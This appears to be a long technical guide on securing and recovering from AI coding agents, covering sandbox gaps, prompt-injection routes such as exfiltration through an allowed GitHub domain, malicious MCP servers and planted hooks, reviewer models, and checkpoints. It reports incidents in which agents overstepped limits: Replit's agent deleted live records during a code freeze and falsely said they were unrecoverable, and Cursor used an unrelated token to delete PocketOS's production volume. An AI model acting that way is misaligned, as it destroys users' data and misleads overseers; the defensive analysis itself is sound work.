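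Some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from inside it because they don't use the proxy that handles network traffic. Developers can exclude such tools from the sandbox, but an excluded command runs with the developer's full access. If the command acts on a project file, the model can edit that file first and thereby control what runs outside the sandbox.

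### Servers and hooks outside the sandbox

Neither product's command sandbox contains local MCP servers.

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the developer turns it on | On |
| Network for sandboxed commands | New domains need approval | Off |
| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the developer's full access | Outside the command rules, with separate controls |
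| Hooks | Outside, with the developer's full access | The developer must review and trust them first, unless an administrator manages them |

Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the source code from February, found that the main Codex process ran without a sandbox and started MCP servers as child processes. That version is old, but according to OpenAI's later documentation, the rules for commands still don't apply to MCP servers. In Adversa AI's tests of four command-line agents, including Gemini CLI, a project's MCP server could also start outside any sandbox.

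A malicious local server can therefore read the SSH key even if the sandbox blocks shell commands from reading it. Defaults change between versions, so a team that uses Cursor or Gemini CLI should test its set-up. The team can connect a harmless server that tries to create a file in the home folder, then ask the agent to try the same with a shell command. If only the server succeeds, the sandbox restricts shell commands but not local servers.

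To contain the servers, the team has to put the whole agent inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this:

- Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta program, applies the same operating-system limits to Claude Code and everything it starts. It doesn't need Docker.
- A container holds the agent, its tools and a copy of the project or a link to it. Anthropic's example includes a firewall that blocks unapproved addresses.
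- A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and gives the strongest separation.

The sandbox runtime has two gaps that a team should close. Claude Code needs to write to its configuration folder, so an injected instruction could leave a hook there that runs unprotected the next time the developer starts Claude Code without the sandbox. The team can deny writes to the files that define hooks and servers. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only when it starts, so it doesn't protect those in a repository that the agent clones later.

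A container protects only the files and credentials that the team keeps out of it. If a developer mounts their home folder in the container, code running there can read any SSH keys in that folder. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container without its inner sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login credentials.

### Why an allowed domain can still leak data

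Network limits matter most when a command can read something valuable. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy on the developer's machine, which checks the requested hostname against an allowlist. The list starts empty, and the developer must normally approve each new domain. A stricter setting refuses every domain that isn't on the list.

Codex is stricter by default, since its commands have no network access. OpenAI documents address filtering as a separate setting that is off by default, so a developer who turns on only network access gives commands unrestricted access. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

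An allowlist of domains can't distinguish between accounts on the same service. Suppose the online shop's team allows github.com so that its agent can download libraries. An injected command could then copy private code into an attacker's repository on github.com, and the proxy would allow it because the hostname is approved. The ContextCrush demonstration sent data out through a GitHub issue. Restricting the permissions of the developer's GitHub token might not prevent this, because the attacker's instructions could include a token for the attacker's account.

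Anthropic names github.com when it warns about this risk. Its proxy doesn't look inside encrypted traffic by default, and code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as an allowed one. A team that needs a stronger limit can run its own proxy that decrypts traffic and checks which repository or account each request concerns. The team can also copy the required libraries to an internal server and remove github.com from the list of allowed domains.

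The allowlist covers only sandboxed commands. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and a remote MCP server receives whatever the model puts into a call. A team therefore has to check each of these routes before assuming that network access is restricted to the allowlist.

### Keeping keys out of the agent's reach

Blocking a key stops its theft but can also stop the work, because a command that publishes a package or opens a pull request has to log in. Claude Code can instead give the command a placeholder. For a GitHub token, the process works as follows:

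1. The developer lists the environment variable that holds the token and the host that may receive it.
2. Claude Code starts the command with a random placeholder in place of the token.
3. The command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination and puts in the real token if that host is on the list.

The command never has the real token, so it can't log the token or send it to an attacker. If the developer doesn't name a host in step 1, the proxy adds the real token to requests for every allowed domain. The feature depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. For credential files, the placeholder works only on Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, while macOS blocks the file completely.

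The placeholder hides the real token from an injected command, but the command can still send a request to GitHub, and the proxy will authenticate it. If the token permits deleting a branch, the command can delete the branch, so the token still needs narrow scopes.

Cloud versions of both products also keep keys away from the agent. Codex provides a project's secrets while it installs dependencies, then removes the secrets before the model starts work. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and gives the session a more limited credential. On a developer's own machine, a local MCP server usually holds its own key, which the placeholders for shell commands don't protect.

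### What an approval covers

An approval prompt lets the developer judge an action before it happens, and its usefulness depends on what it shows. In Claude Code, the prompt for a command that will run outside the sandbox has "unsandboxed" in its title, so the developer can see that the command is riskier. But a prompt may still leave out a script's contents or the end of a long command argument.

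Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool that the server has labelled as destructive. This works only if the server labels its tools accurately, and a malicious server can leave out the label.

When a developer tells an agent not to ask again, the approval can cover far more than the action on the screen. Such an approval let Claude Code run the malicious backup script that Schmotz and colleagues tested. A saved rule in Claude Code can also approve a second attempt outside the sandbox. For example, a developer might allow every command that begins with curl, a program for transferring data, just to skip prompts for routine downloads. If the sandbox then blocks one of these commands, Claude Code can repeat it with the developer's full access and no prompt.

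Course slides from UT Austin describe the most permissive case, a rule that allows the shell tool without naming any command. The agent can then run any shell command without an approval prompt, except those that match a list of forbidden commands. The slides recommend adding one rule at a time, when the developer can explain why it is safe to skip the prompt. On this basis, it is easy to defend rules for reading the project's git history, but not a rule for running any Python program.

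### Automatic approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a model that can review an agent's actions in place of the developer. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing agent, which checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It refuses anything it rates as a critical risk and approves high-risk actions only if the user has clearly authorised them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

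The Codex reviewer sees only actions that would otherwise need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or connecting to a blocked address, so a harmful edit inside the project goes ahead without review. OpenAI's guide gives no figure for how often the reviewer approves harmful actions, so a team should test it on examples from its own work, such as a request to upload a customer file that the user never mentioned and a similar request that the user authorised.

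Any such reviewer will make mistakes, and an attacker can look for them. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note that a check that correctly refuses access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. A file rule that the operating system enforces doesn't have this weakness, although it may have others. Anthropic accordingly describes its classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

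### Fewer prompts or more

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a strong sandbox should replace many approval prompts. Anthropic says that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they approve. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that developers can rely on enforced limits and not just on the agent's intentions. If commands can't reach the SSH key or the internet, there is little need for approval before each test run.

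According to Inventive HQ, a technology firm, Anthropic claims that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't show whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, or how many harmful actions they approved before and after sandboxing.

One argument against reducing approval prompts is that a sandbox limits damage but doesn't check whether the agent's work is correct. An agent can write a security flaw into the project folder, where it has permission to write. It can also change a build script that someone later runs outside the sandbox, and OpenAI advises treating such changes as sensitive. Prompts for shell commands often wouldn't catch either problem, because they can show a developer the build command without showing the altered script. Reviewing the finished changes before anyone runs or merges them is more likely to help.

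Fewer approval prompts therefore make sense if the sandbox includes the MCP servers, the credentials inside it have narrow permissions and a person reviews the changes. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't include MCP servers, and Anthropic says it isn't enough by itself for unattended work. Prompts remain useful for actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as contacting a new address or writing to a production service. There should be few enough prompts for a developer to read each one.

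### Tracking secret and untrusted data

Approval prompts and domain rules apply to one action at a time, but the danger often comes from what the agent read earlier. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted and secret if any part is secret. A rule can then stop the agent from sending secret data to a public destination after untrusted text has entered the session.

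Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the bug in issue 42 on a public project, and the bug involves settings in a private repository.

| Step | Labels on the session afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer types the request | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads issue 42 | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads the private settings | Untrusted, secret | Allowed |
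| The agent saves a fix in the private repository | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, because the repository is private |
| The agent posts a comment on issue 42 | Untrusted, secret | Blocked |

The last step fails even if a hidden instruction in the issue has completely taken control of the model, because the harness applies the rule and the model can't change the labels. The rule also blocks a harmless comment that says only "fixed in the next release", because the harness uses one pair of labels for the whole session and can't detect that the comment contains nothing from the private settings.

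CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, track data in more detail. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe them, the agent first writes a program to complete the task. Software can then follow each piece of data through the program before or while it runs. In the example, the program would post a fixed sentence, and the analysis would show that no private setting goes into it. If the program tried to add a password to the comment, the harness could block only that call.

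Agents with this protection finish somewhat fewer tasks. In its developers' 2025 evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. These tasks are unlike repairing software, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents.

The analysis is hard to apply to coding because it needs tools with clear effects, such as one that posts a comment. A shell command can start a build that reads and writes hundreds of files, and the command's text doesn't show where the data goes. Combining the methods could help, with a sandbox without network access containing the shell and the labels controlling the MCP calls that send data out.

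The other difficulty is that an agent often has to change its plan because of what it reads. If issue 42 depends on issue 41, a useful agent will read issue 41 too. Christodorescu and colleagues note that prompt injection exploits this same ability, and that the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A program written in advance can't allow for every such discovery, but a system that lets outside text rewrite the program gives up much of the protection.

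The harness is a good place to apply these rules because it receives each tool call before the call runs. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing MCP defences and found that most protect individual tools, while the harness has much less protection. However, a local server can read and send files without going through the harness, so labels can't replace a sandbox around that server.

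### What the model provider receives

The controls so far let the model see any data the agent is allowed to read. With a cloud model, that data leaves the machine during normal work. Anthropic states that even with a sandbox, the developer's prompts and the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic or another chosen provider. A rule that denies reading a file keeps the file from the provider only if the rule covers every tool that could read it.

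*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes sending the cloud model a description of the data instead of the data. Software on the developer's machine extracts the relevant facts, removes sensitive items, generalizes the remaining details and puts them in a fixed format. The cloud model returns a plan, which the local software checks and carries out on the real files. A budget limits how much the model can learn about each item over several requests.

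In tests with 60 tasks and four cloud models, the system disclosed none of the sensitive items that the researchers tracked. Three of the four models scored above 0.79 for plan quality, and the full set of protections reduced usefulness by less than 2.2%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a project's structure can still reveal what kind of project it is.

The approach suits planning better than programming. Without seeing the code, a cloud model can decide that an agent should inspect the payment module, but it can't find the faulty line. A local model would have to do that, and Yu and colleagues describe local models as weaker planners than the best cloud models.

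## Restoring files and sandboxes from checkpoints

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the agent can still ruin files it has permission to change. A checkpoint is a saved state of the agent's work that a developer can restore. Its recovery boundary is the set of things it restores, and everything else stays as the agent left it.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems by recovery boundary, meaning what each one saves. Some save only the conversation and the agent's progress through a task. Others save the project's files, or a whole sandbox with its running programs.

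### Conversation and workflow state

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. LangGraph represents an agent's work as a graph of operations, such as model calls and tool calls. If the developer turns on saving, LangGraph records the messages, intermediate results and pending operations after each step. CrewAI saves after each completed task by default.

These checkpoints let an agent continue after a crash without starting over. CrewAI skips the tasks it has recorded as complete, while LangGraph repeats every operation after the chosen checkpoint, including tool calls. A repeated tool call could send the same email twice, and neither framework restores files the agent has changed.

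### Project files and the shadow repository

Many coding agents save a project's files in a shadow Git repository, a second repository that records the project folder but stores its history separately. To create a checkpoint, the harness commits the folder's current state there, so the developer's own commits and branches don't change. The shadow repository can also hold files that the developer never added to Git. To restore a checkpoint, the harness copies the saved versions back into the project.

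Cline, Gemini CLI, IBM's Bob, Hermes (an open-source agent from Nous Research) and the experimental feature described in Kiro's *Checkpointing* all work this way. Claude Code instead copies individual files before its editing tools change them. This difference affects which changes made by shell commands a developer can undo.

| Product | When it saves | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|
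| Claude Code | At each prompt, for files its editing tools change | Not tracked, unless an editing tool had also changed the file |
| Cline | After every file edit or command | Tracked |
| Hermes | Before file edits and a fixed list of destructive commands | Saved before listed commands such as rm |
| Gemini CLI | Before its file-writing tools run | Reversible only if an earlier snapshot exists |
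| IBM Bob | When a task begins and before file edits | No automatic snapshot before a command |

Claude Code and Cline save checkpoints by default, but developers have to turn the feature on in Hermes and Gemini CLI. Cline's *Checkpoints* warns that in very large repositories, saving after every action may slow the agent down and take up a lot of storage.

Hermes limits this overhead by restricting what it saves. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, it keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default, skips any file over 10 MB and caps the whole store at 500 MB. It also skips repositories nested inside the project and folders with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded files such as those in node_modules, where npm installs packages. Hermes doesn't checkpoint files inside a container, so a team that isolates it this way needs another way to undo its changes.

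Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days. Anthropic says that rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and that it skips symbolic and hard links, which make one file available under more than one path.

### Restoring files, conversation or both

In Claude Code and Cline, the developer can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files makes sense when the discussion was useful but the code was wrong. Restoring only the conversation keeps good code and removes a confusing exchange from the model's context.

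Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a single command that restores the project files and the conversation history. The command then proposes the original tool call again, so that the developer can run it, change it or ignore it.

To protect the developer's own work, Hermes's ordinary rollback restores only files that still match what its editing tools last wrote. It also undoes the latest conversation turn. A full rollback restores the other saved files too, but overwrites any edits the developer has made to them since. Hermes saves the current state first, so the developer can reverse the rollback.

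### One session under each recovery boundary

Suppose a coding agent working on an online shop's code receives one prompt. It edits a payment file with its editing tool, then uses a shell command to delete a folder of test data that nobody had added to Git. It starts a test server, changes a settings file outside the project with another shell command, and pushes a branch to GitHub. The developer then restores a checkpoint saved just before the first edit.

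The table includes two sandbox systems. E2B is a commercial service that runs agents in cloud sandboxes. DeltaBox (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a research sandbox designed for agents that often return to earlier states. In the table, "Yes" means that restoring the checkpoint reverses the action.

| Action | LangGraph or CrewAI | Claude Code | Cline | E2B | DeltaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
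| Edits a tracked file | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes an untracked folder | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts a server | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the server is part of the agent's process tree |
| Changes a file outside the project | No | No | No | Yes, if the file is in the sandbox | No |
| Pushes a branch | No | No | No | No | No |

Hermes would also have a copy of the deleted folder, unless its size limits or exclusions applied. But the developer would need the full rollback to restore it, because Hermes hadn't written those files itself. Gemini CLI's snapshot from before the first edit covers the whole project, so restoring it should bring the folder back too. If the agent had deleted the folder before making any edits, Gemini CLI would have had no snapshot to restore.

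In Claude Code, whether rewinding reverses a change depends on which tool made it. The documentation describes tracking changes by tool and mentions no limit to the project folder, so rewinding should also reverse a change to the settings file outside that folder if the agent made it with the editing tool.

E2B saves a snapshot only when an application requests one, so the shop's developers have to add that request to their workflow. Restoring a snapshot creates a new sandbox from the saved files and memory. The developer should then shut down the old sandbox, where the test server may still be running.

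None of these checkpoints removes the branch from GitHub. The developer has to delete it there, and by then a colleague or an automated job may have used it. The checkpoints don't restore a production database either, so it needs its own restore method.

### How sandbox snapshots stay cheap

Saving a sandbox's complete files and memory after every action would be slow, and most of the copying would be unnecessary. Dong and colleagues measured how much changed at each step while an agent repaired software. On average, the agent changed 12.2% of its process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore records only the changes:

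1. When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top.
2. If the agent later changes a file, DeltaBox writes the changed 4 KB blocks to the new layer and leaves the old version intact. This is called copy-on-write.
3. DeltaBox also makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The duplicate shares memory with the running process, and the operating system copies a page of memory only when one of them changes it.
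4. In the background, DeltaBox saves the changed memory to disk, in case it later has to discard the frozen process to free memory.
5. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox switches back to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen one.

DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, while the agent was already waiting for the language model. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had discarded the frozen process. In the same tests, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore.

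The agents in these tests tried several possible repairs and often went back to an earlier one. Managing saved states took 1% to 2% of total time on DeltaBox and 39% to 51% on the systems it was compared with. A developer who rewinds only twice a day would hardly notice whether a rewind took two milliseconds or half a second.

The frozen processes also take up memory. Without cleanup, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard states that the search will never revisit, and it can skip checkpoints after commands that only read files. In one test, 77% of checkpoints followed such commands.

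DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores less than E2B does. It runs many attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating-system kernel and all files outside the task's repository. Restoring one attempt doesn't reverse changes to those shared files.

### Whether agents work better when they can go back

Checkpoints mostly serve developers, but an agent can also use them to abandon a failed approach. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that lets the agent decide when to do this. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files before each model decision. A stuck agent chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

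The researchers tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, and after every submission the agent learns only the first requirement it failed. A run ends in failure if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, agents that could only continue from their current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. The completion rate also rose in two other harnesses, from 58.5% to 81.7% in one and from 67.1% to 82.9% in the other.

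One task shows where the gain can come from. An agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. Both with and without AgentRewind, the agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote those files. Without AgentRewind, it could not recreate the exact originals. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its finished repairs and used the correct setting.

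MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts completed 70.8% of tasks, so discarding all the work was worse than continuing.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested both methods on the same 50 failed runs. Prompting the agent to continue and try something different rescued 8% of them. AgentRewind rescued 30%, so most runs still failed even when the agent could go back.

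The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| What the agent could use | MettleBench tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and context, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but leaving the files changed was worse than not rewinding at all. It left the agent with a context that no longer matched the files. Restoring only the conversation in Claude Code or Cline creates the same mismatch, so a developer who does this should tell the agent which changes are still in place. The result without the note suggests that a developer who restores both the conversation and the files should explain in the next prompt what failed, or the agent may try it again.

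An agent may not detect that it needs to return to an earlier checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that reviews the agent's progress at intervals and can trigger a rollback. The model chooses the latest checkpoint from before the problem arose, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible. This approach improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods on three benchmarks.

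AgentRewind restores only the workspace. If an abandoned attempt wrote to a remote database, the agent returns to a context from before the write, but the written data remains in the database.

### The reported loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data and had told Claude Code to work on copies. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last one, Claude Code had to replace an old test copy of the project.

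The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the live files. According to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, Claude Code wrote a Python script to remove the old copy and guarded it against following symbolic links, but junctions are a different kind of link. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the test copy. It also deleted the project's local Git history.

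Nobody has independently confirmed this account. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files, and the Reddit post is no longer available. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* quotes no reply from Anthropic. The articles agree on the figures, but they all rely on the developer's post. The explanation is technically plausible, since junctions work as described.

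If the account is accurate, Claude Code's checkpoints would have recovered very little, because a script run from the shell deleted the files. Rewinding could at most have restored files that the editing tools had changed earlier in the session.

Cline's method would have covered the live files if they were in the open project and the script hadn't also reached the shadow repository. Hermes might not have saved them, because a Python script isn't on its list of destructive commands. Hermes would have needed an earlier snapshot, such as one taken before the agent wrote the script. If the live files and the test copy were in the same project folder, they may also have exceeded Hermes's limit of 50,000 files.

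Reddit users mostly blamed the developer for not pushing the project to a remote repository such as GitHub. Pushing it would have saved the history and the committed files. But the surviving Git index, which lists the files that Git tracks, contained only 7,221 paths, so most of the 48,218 deleted files were either outside Git or part of Git's own storage. Recovering the untracked files would have required an ordinary backup. Running the job in a container with only a copy of the project would have prevented the script from accessing the live files.

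A local checkpoint can also disappear with the files it protects. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude deleted developer Sebastien Guillemot's home folder in the cleanup step of a test. Hermes and Gemini CLI keep their shadow repositories in the home folder, so a deletion like this could remove them too. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

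### Checkpoints and ordinary Git habits

Anthropic says Claude Code's checkpoints don't replace version control. They are convenient for undoing the last few minutes of work, but they expire and other developers can't see them. A Git commit lasts until someone removes it and gives a reviewer a fixed version to compare with the agent's changes.

Before a long session, a developer can commit the current work and start the agent on a new branch. If the result is bad, the developer can delete the branch and return to the commit. This restores only what the developer committed, so it wouldn't bring back the untracked test data in the online shop example. A shadow repository is useful for restoring such files and for undoing steps between commits.

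A worktree is an extra working folder with its own branch, attached to the same repository. It keeps the agent's edits apart from the developer's unfinished work and lets several agents work at once. Nous Research recommends using a separate worktree for each Hermes session, with checkpoints as extra protection.

A worktree doesn't confine the agent, however, and the script in the Reddit account could have followed a junction out of one. All worktrees of a repository also share one copy of its history, so an agent that deletes that copy damages them all. Pushing commits to a remote repository protects against this, as long as the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete or overwrite the remote copy. Large data files and local settings that don't belong in Git need a backup that the agent can't reach.

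## Undoing changes in databases and remote services

File checkpoints don't cover data on remote services. If an agent deletes rows from a production database, the developer can get them back only from a copy that survived the deletion. Coding agents deleted live company data in two prominent incidents, at Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. Both companies eventually recovered the data, but neither recovery went as the user expected.

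### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts applications. According to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code during a code freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover them.

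That was false. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post saying that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* a Replit spokesperson credited the product's checkpoints. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself.

SaaStr and Replit agree on the main cause. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so the agent was always working on live data. SaaStr admits it hadn't realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the databases automatically.

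SaaStr calls the agent's false statement a lie and an attempt to hide the deletion, while Replit's spokesperson called it a hallucination. TechTarget reports that Masad attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation. Replit's explanation is more convincing, since SaaStr also lists the missing documentation among the causes. A developer who has lost data should check the provider's documentation or ask its support staff, because the agent may lack information about what the provider has kept.

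The shared database probably also explains why the rollback worked. Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback of the whole development environment, including database changes. Because there was only one database, that included the live records. Replit now states that rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database. Separating the development and production databases makes a repeat of the accident less likely, but production data then needs its own method of recovery.

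### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. It kept its production database on Railway, a hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account of what happened on 24 April:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match.
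2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway.
3. It searched for a Railway token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It used the token to call Railway's API directly. The call deleted the production volume, and the backups stored with it, in nine seconds.

Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

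Railway recovered all of the customer's data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The three-month data gap that Crane first reported was therefore temporary.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether tokens could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token had full control. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because none of those ordinary tokens is described as limited to particular operations. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected production, but one for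 managing production domains might not have.

Crane cites Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups for every customer at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

Crane published the agent's explanation of the deletion. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards, when asked. The explanation also quotes a rule against destructive commands, but that rule was about Git.

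Railway recommends that agents use its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent with a terminal and an old token on disk can still ignore the MCP server and call the API, as Cursor did, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### Where backups live and who can delete them

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. PocketOS had recent backups, but it lost access to them through the same call that deleted the data. A backup on another disk is enough to protect against disk failure, but an agent with an account-wide token can delete both disks. The backup therefore also needs to be in a different account or under a rule that prevents deletion for a fixed time.

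A team can list every credential on the machine where the agent runs, including those in forgotten files, and check whether any one of them allows deleting both the production data and the latest backup. If one does, the team can send backup copies to an account whose credentials aren't on any developer's machine. The production system may need permission to add backups to that account, but not to remove them.

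A practice restore is also worthwhile because it shows how old the newest usable copy is and how long recovery takes. Crane learned both only after his customers had lost their bookings. Railway's disaster backups saved the data, or at least could have, but a customer can't base a recovery plan on a copy that only the provider can restore.

### Point-in-time restore

A point-in-time restore returns a database to its state at a chosen past moment. The service typically keeps an earlier copy and a log of every change since, then replays the log on that copy up to the chosen moment. Replit turns this on for each production database with a seven-day window, and users can restore to any second within it. Users on any plan can shorten the window to as little as six hours or turn the feature off, and those on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend it to 28 days.

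Restoring a database to an earlier state removes good changes along with bad ones. Suppose an agent wipes the delivery addresses from an online shop's orders at 10:00 and a developer notices at 14:00. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour, restoring the database to 09:59 brings back the addresses but discards about 200 newer orders. The payment company will still have charged those customers. PocketOS had this problem on a larger scale after it restored the three-month-old backup. Some newer customers still paid through Stripe, a payment service, but had no accounts in the restored database.

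Replit's restore replaces the live data, and the user can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one. The shop should therefore export the 200 orders before restoring. If a service can restore to a separate database, it is safer to leave the live one running and copy only the missing addresses into it.

The window also has to be long enough for someone to notice the damage. A six-hour window wouldn't cover a mistake made on Friday afternoon and found on Saturday morning. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the window or turn the feature off.

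Replit also offers daily backups on its paid plans, kept for seven days on Core and up to 28 days on the larger plans. They cost less than a long restore window, but restoring one could lose almost a day's work. When a user restores a backup, Replit keeps the replaced data, but the user needs help from support staff to recover it.

Restoring a production database on Replit doesn't roll back the code. If the agent changed both, users have to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and republish the app. Otherwise the new code may query a column that no longer exists.

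### Database branches

A database branch is a separate version of a database that starts with the same contents. Like DeltaBox's checkpoints, it relies on copy-on-write, so creating one doesn't require a full copy. Neon, a database company, says its branches let Replit save an app's code and data together as a checkpoint.

An agent can try a migration on a branch of the shop's database while customers continue to use the original. If the migration drops the wrong column, the developer deletes the branch. If the migration works, the developer usually has to run it again on the production database, because the branch lacks the orders that have arrived since it was created. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Dolt, a database that can also merge branches, much as Git merges code.

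A database branch starts with the same customer records as the original, so the team has to remove or replace any that the agent shouldn't read.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Afterwards, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

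The delay only helps if it applies to every way of deleting data and an agent can't skip it with a second command. It also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites the data on a volume without deleting the volume. For the shop, setting every price to zero could do as much harm as deleting the price table, but the service would treat the change as an ordinary update.

### Holding changes until approval

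A team can also hold an agent's changes until a person approves them, a method often called a staged commit. Railway's staged changes feature collects edits to a project, such as removing a database, and shows the user the differences. The edits take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual edits first.

The same idea works for records. In IT Brew, the consultant CJ Combs describes an agent that updated a cleaning company's records of completed jobs. The agent might have overwritten a correct record and affected workers' pay. Combs added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can reject mistakes.

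Held changes are easy to abandon because nobody else has acted on them yet. But an agent often needs the result of one step before it can take the next. For example, it may need an account number to add an order for a new customer, but the service may not assign that number while the account's creation is on hold. Holding both changes as one group solves this inside a single database but is much harder across two companies' services. A reviewer also has to understand the proposed changes, and may miss one wrong row among thousands.

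### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new operation that reverses the effect of an earlier one. For example, if an agent creates a calendar event, the compensating action cancels it. This works on services without snapshots or an undo button, but someone has to know what to reverse. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends that agents leave critical changes to scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation.

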